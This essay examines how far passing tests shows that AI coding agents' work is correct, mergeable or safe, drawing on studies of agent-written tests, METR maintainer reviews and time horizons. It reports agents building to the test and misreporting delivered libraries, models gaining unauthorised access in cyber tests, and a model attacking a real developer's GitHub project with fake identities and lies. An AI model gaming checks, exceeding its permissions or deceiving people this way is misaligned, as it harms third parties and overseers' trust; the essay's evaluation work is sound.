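Checkers can also fail together because they lack the same piece of information. In an article for O'Reilly, a developer in Brooklyn describes asking Claude Code for an app that would show when to leave home for the bus. The agent chose the wrong stop, so the app accurately predicted the wait for buses going in the opposite direction. A reviewer who saw only the code would have missed the mistake, because the code didn't show where the developer wanted to go.

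### Tests the agent wrote

Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, describes the same problem in a larger project. He built Zabriskie, a social app for concertgoers, mostly with AI agents. Claude Code wrote more than 150 tests that operate the app in a browser, and all of them passed. When a user tapped a button to say they were going to a show, the app should have saved this and published a post for their friends. It saved the attendance and showed a confirmation, but for some shows the post never appeared. The code put an empty value into a database field that required an identifier, and the error handling discarded the resulting error. Meiklejohn had read the change before accepting it and thought it looked right. He found the fault days later, after noticing that the feed had gone quiet.

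The agent's test checked that the button was on the page but never opened the feed to look for the post. Meiklejohn's explanation is that an agent writes its test just after building a feature, so the test covers what it built (a button) and not what the user wants to do with it. He found several such bugs. In one, a button for watching livestreams disappeared every evening because of a time-zone error, but the test had only checked for it during the day.

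He doesn't report how many bugs the 150 tests did catch. A larger study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), gives a better idea of how much a passing run shows. It gave ten models 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent began each request in a new conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agent never learned the result.

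The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed their hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. 59% of the failed submissions had followed a passing test run.

The agents' testing may still have helped, because when a test exposes a bug, the agent fixes it before submitting and the bug never appears in these figures. But by the time an agent submits, passing its own tests adds almost no evidence that the work is right.

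Some of the failures were probably caused by flaws in the benchmark. Language models used the hidden tests to write the descriptions of the requests, and people have not yet checked a sample of them. Another model reran the doubtful cases and classified 795 of the 4,787 failures, about one in six, as caused by tests that were stricter than the description or contradicted it.

### What one missed mistake does to later work

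The agents completed about 95% of requests when they handled each one separately, starting from code written by the projects' own developers, but only 51% of the chains. Much of that gap comes from compounding. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. On average, 39% of attempts at a chain had no failures, and in most of the other successful attempts the agent happened to repair the damage before the end.

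Requests that came after an unnoticed mistake failed about 18 percentage points more often than requests that followed correct work. To check whether these requests were simply harder, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same ones starting from the developers' correct code. The failure rates were 9 to 19 points lower. The smallest of those differences could be chance, but the other two are too large for that, so the broken code itself appears to cause much of the increase in failures.

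Agents often broke things they had built themselves. In one chain of requests, GPT-5.6 had to change a feature it had added in the previous request, with no memory of that conversation. It found from the project's history that the feature was only one commit old, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned it. Two of the hidden tests from the previous request then failed.

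The correctness of the earlier code mattered more than who had written it. When the agents built on their own code after it had passed the hidden tests, they did nearly as well as when they built on the developers' code, with an average difference of about one point.

### Tests somebody else wrote

Tests that the agent didn't write can catch a misunderstanding that its own tests would repeat. But an agent that can run them may start to treat passing them as the whole job. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. They gave agents a working data table from Fluent UI, a collection of interface components for the web framework React, and asked them to rebuild it for another framework, Angular. The result had to be a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers could put into their own applications.

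The researchers had 222 hidden tests of the table's behavior, such as whether clicking a column heading sorts the rows. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests operated a demo page in a browser. An agent that ran the tests built its own demo page and saw each test's name and whether it passed.

The study tested two agents in GitHub's Copilot software, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each agent did three runs under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests, and the researchers scored the work afterwards. In the second, they could run the tests as often as they liked but were told to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal." The third condition removed that warning and some of the guidance on how to work.

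The researchers then inspected four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. They recorded whether the demo page used the library for each part.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs with library parts unused or missing | GPT: tests passed | GPT: runs with library parts unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
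| Tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. Their unit tests checked small pieces of code separately and didn't exercise the table as a user would. One Claude agent decided against testing in a browser because "the unit tests cover the logic," but it had missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

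Agents given the tests scored nearly perfectly, except in one GPT run where the agent never ran them and scored 161. But in 2 of the 6 Claude runs and 5 of the 6 GPT runs, at least one part of the library was unused or missing because the agent had written the working code directly into the demo page. In the mildest case this affected only row selection, while in the worst a GPT agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. In its closing message, that agent described standalone components and reported that all the tests had passed.

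Ma and colleagues checked all 12 parts that existed but appeared unused by replacing the library's code for each one with code that does nothing, then rerunning the tests. The score did not change for any of them. In one GPT run, the table passed all 29 resizing tests both before and after the change, so the demo page could not have been relying on the library for resizing. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change cut the passes from 29 to 17.

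### Is this reward hacking?

Ma and colleagues don't consider the agents' behaviour reward hacking, which in their view exploits a flawed or leaky measure. They argue that their tests were neither flawed nor leaky, because a correct library passes all 222, none rewards wrong behaviour, and the agents couldn't read the source. They call this behaviour "building to the test".

The distinction is useful because it shows that accurate tests can still lead to the wrong product, but it is less sharp than the paper makes it sound. The tests had a gap, since they couldn't detect whether the table's behaviour came from the library or the demo. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe," which is close to a description of exploiting a grader. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents understood what they were doing. Some planning notes suggest that they did,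 but the closing messages suggest that they couldn't see the difference between what they had promised and what they had built.

The problem came partly from letting the agent build the page on which the tests ran. To score the runs without test access, the researchers wrote their own demo page for each library. If they had done the same for the other runs, the agents would have lost marks for the missing libraries.

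The experiment covers two agents and one task, with three runs for each combination, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The scores without test access also depend on the researchers' own demo pages, and correcting an error in one page lowered a GPT score from 170 to 148. The conditions also differed in effort, since Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them.

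Some of the same results are good evidence for the loop. In four of its six runs with the tests, Claude scored 222 and every inspected part of the library was in use. Its best score without the tests was 189. Failing tests led it to add dozens of behaviours it would otherwise have left out. But even in those four runs, it wrote no tests of its own and left out the file needed to publish the library. It had supplied both in every run without the tests.

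### A compiler built against test suites

The most ambitious published example of the loop is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it at Anthropic in early 2026. A script restarted each agent whenever it finished a task, and the agent then chose the next problem, often a failing test. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

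Carlini spent most of his effort on the checks. He writes that the check has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem." Compiling Linux was the hardest stage, because all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. He solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault was somewhere in those files, so each agent could work on a different bug.

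Carlini also acknowledges the compiler's limits. It still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisation turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. He warns that passing tests tempt people to think the work is finished, which he says is seldom true.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who has spent much of his career on compilers, calls the compiler real progress and a milestone for the industry. But he thinks several of its design choices suggest a system optimised to pass its tests, and he predicts that it will not generalise well beyond them.

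Regehr (2026) tested a compiler with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his research group that generate random C programs and detect when a compiler silently mistranslates one. An early trial found 14 errors in 101 Csmith programs and 5 in 101 YARPGen programs, far more than a 99% pass rate would suggest. Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bugs. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 random programs from each tool overnight and found no more errors. That result would be unlikely if the true error rate on such programs were above roughly 1.5 in 100,000.

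Lattner was right that the released compiler was much weaker than its test results suggested, but the weakness was easier to repair than he had implied. The bugs Regehr found were basic ones, the kind a programmer makes by not reading the C standard closely, and a different check exposed them quickly. He had earlier thought it quite possible that the compiler would be hopelessly specialised for its original tests.

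His clean result doesn't show that the compiler rejects invalid programs. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) points out that it does no type checking and accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole records. Csmith and YARPGen generate valid programs, so running them could not have revealed this, however many times. The agents could have used a separate, existing set of tests for the standard's rules.

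### A second model as reviewer

A team without outside tests might ask another model to review the code. Cuadron and Gupta tried this with their ten models. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations, half right and half wrong, with authorship hidden. It could write and run tests before deciding. The reviewers were correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models caught more of them but rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. In the earlier example, where 20% of drafts are wrong, about 17% of the accepted work would still be wrong with the best reviewer in the study (Claude Opus 5.5). With GPT-6 Astra, the figure would be about 19.5%, and the model would also reject more than half of the correct drafts.

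Using a reviewer model from another company doesn't solve this. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code, which looks like the effect of a shared misunderstanding. But they also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. They were stricter when reviewing other models' code, but not noticeably better at telling correct code from wrong code.

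This test was hard because every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it, and some may have been wrong only according to an unfair hidden test. Reviewers would probably catch more mistakes in ordinary first drafts. Still, like many automatic code reviewers, these reviewers had little to go on beyond the description of the request that the author had also been given.

A model that writes tests from the description alone, before seeing any code, avoids repeating the code author's mistakes but can make new ones. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models do this, only 30% to 56% of the resulting test suites accepted the correct implementation by the project's developers.

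### When the loop helps

The loop works best when each round gives the agent a fact it didn't have. In the BOBA study, five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their missed mistakes in one attempt after receiving a message saying only that verification had failed. Starting a fresh conversation without the message brought no improvement. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after a failed one, but mistakes that an agent can repair from so little information may also be less harmful.

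With one such message after every failed request, the ten models completed 59% of chains on average, up from 51% without it. The repairs sometimes broke something else. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times.

In the study, the message came from hidden tests, which a real customer doesn't have. But a customer can try the software, and the message doesn't have to be right every time. In a trial with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of chains completed by at most 2 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each change before asking for the next one, because by the time of a later check the agent will have built on any mistake.

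Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, recommends giving agents checks for competing requirements. His example is a small function that a compiler uses to infer facts about a number, such as whether it must be even. The function has to be sound, meaning it never returns anything false, and precise, meaning it returns as much information as it can. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a function can be sound by returning no information, or precise if it is allowed to return false information. Regehr gave Codex one tool that checked soundness and another that measured precision. He judged the results better than any he had seen in a real compiler or his own group's earlier work, but gives no figures for the comparison. He also expects that Claude's compiler would have avoided its translation bugs if the agents had used the compiler-testing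 tools Csmith and YARPGen from the start.

Meiklejohn's remedy is to have the agent use the finished feature and record a video. It taps the button, opens the feed and shows whether the post is there. A person can watch the video in half a minute without reading any code. He also keeps the test suite, because a video shows only that one feature worked once. Fixes make up 24% of all changes in his project, and they often break something nearby.

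The right demonstration depends on what the customer asked for. A video of the data table in Ma and colleagues' experiment would have shown it sorting and resizing perfectly, even in the run that produced no library. Trying to install the library in another application would have revealed the problem at once.

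## Is work that passes tests good enough for the people who need it?

An open-source project's maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official program. They have to look after the code for years, so they care both whether it works and whether the next programmer will understand it. If maintainers would merge most of the changes that pass a benchmark's tests, the benchmark has good criterion validity.

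METR checked this in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that four Claude models and GPT-5 had written for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the reviewers maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx and one maintains the testing tool pytest.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written which patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

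### Allowing for strict reviewers

Since reviewers this strict would reject some good AI patches too, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%, which means maintainers accepted its work half as often as they accepted the human patches. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

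Test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and the study's margins of error don't include the uncertainty this adds. By the usual formula, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would make the gap 16 to 30 points. A gap very likely exists, but its size is uncertain.

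The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a check of 27 issues, they accepted a failing patch for only one. But those issues were not a random sample, and OpenAI's audit found many unfair tests in the same benchmark, so the assumption may have made the gap look somewhat too large.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Some patches that passed the tests did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were long-winded, ignored the project's conventions or were otherwise badly written. A test suite cannot detect that kind of fault because it only runs the code.

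The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. A team that upgraded for the higher score would have gained little more code it could merge unchanged, though the rejected patches may have needed less repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

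Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, so fussiness over final details explains little of the gap.

### Is the gap growing?

Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates. The standard error is 5.5 points, so there is a real possibility that the gap is not growing. The results also differ across the three projects.

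| Project | Gap between tests and maintainers | Change in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points | +21.4 points |
| pytest | 43.1 points | +23.7 points |
| All three | 24.2 points | +9.6 points |

When the analysis included only models that were the best available at release, growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR rightly treats the trend as weak evidence.

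### What the study does not claim

The agents had one attempt at each issue. Human programmers can revise a patch after reading reviewers' comments, and the human patches in the study were the versions that projects had merged. The study therefore compared the agents' first drafts with finished human work. METR does not claim that the results show a limit on what the agents can do, and thinks better instructions and feedback could solve many of the problems.

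The review conditions were also artificial. Maintainers could not run the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. They also ignored missing tests, which a project would normally require, and this favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

A rejected patch may still save hours of work if a maintainer can fix it in ten minutes. METR suggests a study that measures how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision.

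The gap may be wider on larger changes. In an earlier comparison on 18 tasks, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the patches its staff reviewed could be merged unchanged. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. But the sample was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

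METR suspects that similar lessons apply to benchmarks of other professional work, such as GDPval-AA, but its evidence comes only from software.

### Does AI save experienced developers time?

For a developer, the outcome that matters may be how long the whole job takes. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, according to the trial's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

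Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The maintainer study makes the slowdown a little less surprising, because a developer may still have to rewrite a patch that passes the tests.

The slowdown has probably disappeared since then. METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones about 4% faster. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so both include no effect.

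These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they weren't allowed to use AI on them. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to 2 hours each and the other eight to 9.5 hours each, which saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

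The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up, but believes AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Their reluctance is some evidence that the tools are useful, since the developers were giving up paid work on tasks they had chosen themselves. But it cannot replace a measurement, because developers' estimates of their own speed-up were unreliable in the first trial.

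METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI. They had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was more useful for that task. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot cannot show how much time either model saved. A program's running time is also unusually easy to measure, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

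### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's best-known measure expresses test results in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. It can be written as

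chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean that someone can hand over a day's work and rely on the result.

Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In the same paper, models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks.

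This is the best evidence that test scores track a real ability. A model that had only memorised old bug fixes would be unlikely to compete with skilled people on new tasks that take those people hours. But the same graders scored the people and the models, so the comparison does not show whether a maintainer would want the code.

The grader makes a large difference to the horizon. As part of the maintainer study, METR calculated horizons twice from the same SWE-bench patches.

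| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the curve extends beyond them. Still, GPT-5 ranks slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when graded by the tests, but behind it when graded by the maintainers. The choice of grader may therefore affect which model looks better, as well as how good both look.

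### Why the hours are hard to pin down

Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Its task suite was also becoming too easy. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its ability runs out. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66.

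The new suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are still estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A reported 27 hours could then really be about 12 hours or about 62. The growth rate is more dependable, as benchmark rankings are, because a shared error cancels out. The error would not cancel if, for example, METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

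Equal growth in hours may not mean equal growth in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

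### Work that no program can grade

The new report also includes tasks that need human judgment to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

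The models are improving at such work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But the report has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly the improvement will continue. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, and cautioned that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

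OpenAI has begun to publish results from its researchers' everyday use of agents. The agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours in actual work, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tests. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

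In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) argues that such data discredits forecasts based on time horizons. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time and calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. However, he extrapolated the METR-style figures from a general benchmark index rather than using measurements of the same models on METR's tasks.

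An 80% standard is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. In the earlier example, a model with an 8-hour horizon met that standard on 2-hour tasks. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible or too vague to complete, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of about 30 minutes, so its 80% horizon falls by three quarters even though its ability has not changed. This could explain part of Naam's gap, though probably not all of it. The shorter figure is more useful to someone deciding what to delegate, because some of their own requests will also be impossible or too vague.

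The agents also needed human help with some of their work, but they were evidently useful despite this. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. It also reported that several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work.

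METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. This would matter far more than a merged patch. But the public case relies heavily on a benchmark index, so it cannot independently confirm that benchmarks measure useful work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

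### Applying the findings to current models

The 24.2-point gap describes agents from 2024 and 2025, so subtracting it from the score of a model released in late 2026 would not be valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already improved on code quality, and its successors may have narrowed the gap further. The reasons for the gap are more likely to persist than its size, because tests still cannot measure whether code is readable. Newer models also still break working features, as they did in the BOBA study of 20-request chains.

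The 19% slowdown is even less applicable to current agents. It came from developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well, and the second trial suggests that some of the same developers had already become faster with AI. How much time current agents save them is unknown. METR's time horizons cover current models, so their main limitation is the kind of work they measure.

Repeating the maintainer study with newer models would help, but a higher acceptance rate could reflect either better patches or more lenient reviewers. METR points out that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of their projects' code. Including the same 47 human patches would help separate the two explanations, because more lenient reviewers would accept more of those too.

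## Does passing safety tests show that a model is safe?

A model that finishes one difficult task has shown that it can do such tasks. Safety is harder to demonstrate because it concerns something that should never happen, or should happen very rarely. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a row may still grant the next one. Finding a single serious failure shows that the model can fail seriously, but if testers find none, they still have to judge how strongly that result supports the claim that the model is safe.

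### How much a clean record can show

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
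|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. How much this matters depends on the harm the failure does. A rude reply at that rate is a nuisance, but an attack on a stranger's computer that often would be intolerable in a product with millions of users.

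Even these limits hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests as tests and behaves well in them for that reason. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it normally behaves, so the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%.

Testers can also overlook failures that have already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of records, in which a fourth incident was found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The second search is much stronger evidence than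 the first, but a reviewer that doesn't recognise some kind of misconduct will miss it however many records it checks.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Many safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and concluded that they are an inadequate basis for claiming that a model is safe to deploy. Of these, 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and two test for unforeseen behaviour. Most (79%) reduce safety to a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. About two thirds (68%) test the model's response to a single, isolated message.

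Yu and colleagues suggest converting refusal rates into estimates of exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model grants by how common such requests are. They illustrate this with an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, and a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests granted, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
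| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column is the product of the paper's inputs. The paper's printed results for the bottom two rows are different and don't follow from its formula. The model refuses a slightly larger share of sexual requests than of violent ones, but it grants about six times as many sexual requests because people make them far more often. The counts don't measure severity, and 11 bad answers about self-harm may matter more than thousands of the others.

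They also recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. This makes sense for harms the benchmark leaves out, but it isn't true in general. A benchmark of only hostile requests will usually produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use, as their own conversion shows.

A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave substandard answers equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, chiefly because they assumed that many more teenagers use it. The estimate rests on rough guesses about who uses each model, but improving the test could not have provided that information.

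Some safety benchmarks may mainly measure general capability. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. For instance, a model can score higher on a quiz about common misconceptions because it knows more facts, even if it hasn't become more honest. Some of these gains are welcome, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives less bad medical advice. But greater capability also makes a model more useful to criminals, and an average safety score that rises with capability will hide that risk.

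One response is to test a narrower quality. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that "safety" is too broad to validate as a whole, and examines whether HarmBench, a popular set of harmful requests, measures a single tendency to decline them. A valid measure of refusal would be useful, but a model that refuses every harmful request in conversation may still do harm on its own initiative during a long task. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026.

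### An attack on a real developer

A capability test revealed one of the most serious failures of 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI let them use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most they could do. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

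The worst run began with legitimate attempts at the exercise. When these failed, Mythos 5 inferred that the target network was probably downloading software from GitHub and searched for a project there to corrupt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it chose one belonging to a developer with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 used the anonymity network Tor to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a change containing malicious code, and created fake identities to urge the developer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target trusts. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The project's maintainer refused the change. Anthropic later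 called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

AISI accepts part of the blame. Some versions of the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made breaking the rules look like the only way to succeed. As with the impossible tasks behind the attack on Hugging Face, this probably encouraged misconduct. But AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't thought that models with safety training needed to be told.

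Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. This calculation is too simple, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

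### Right answers and wrong actions

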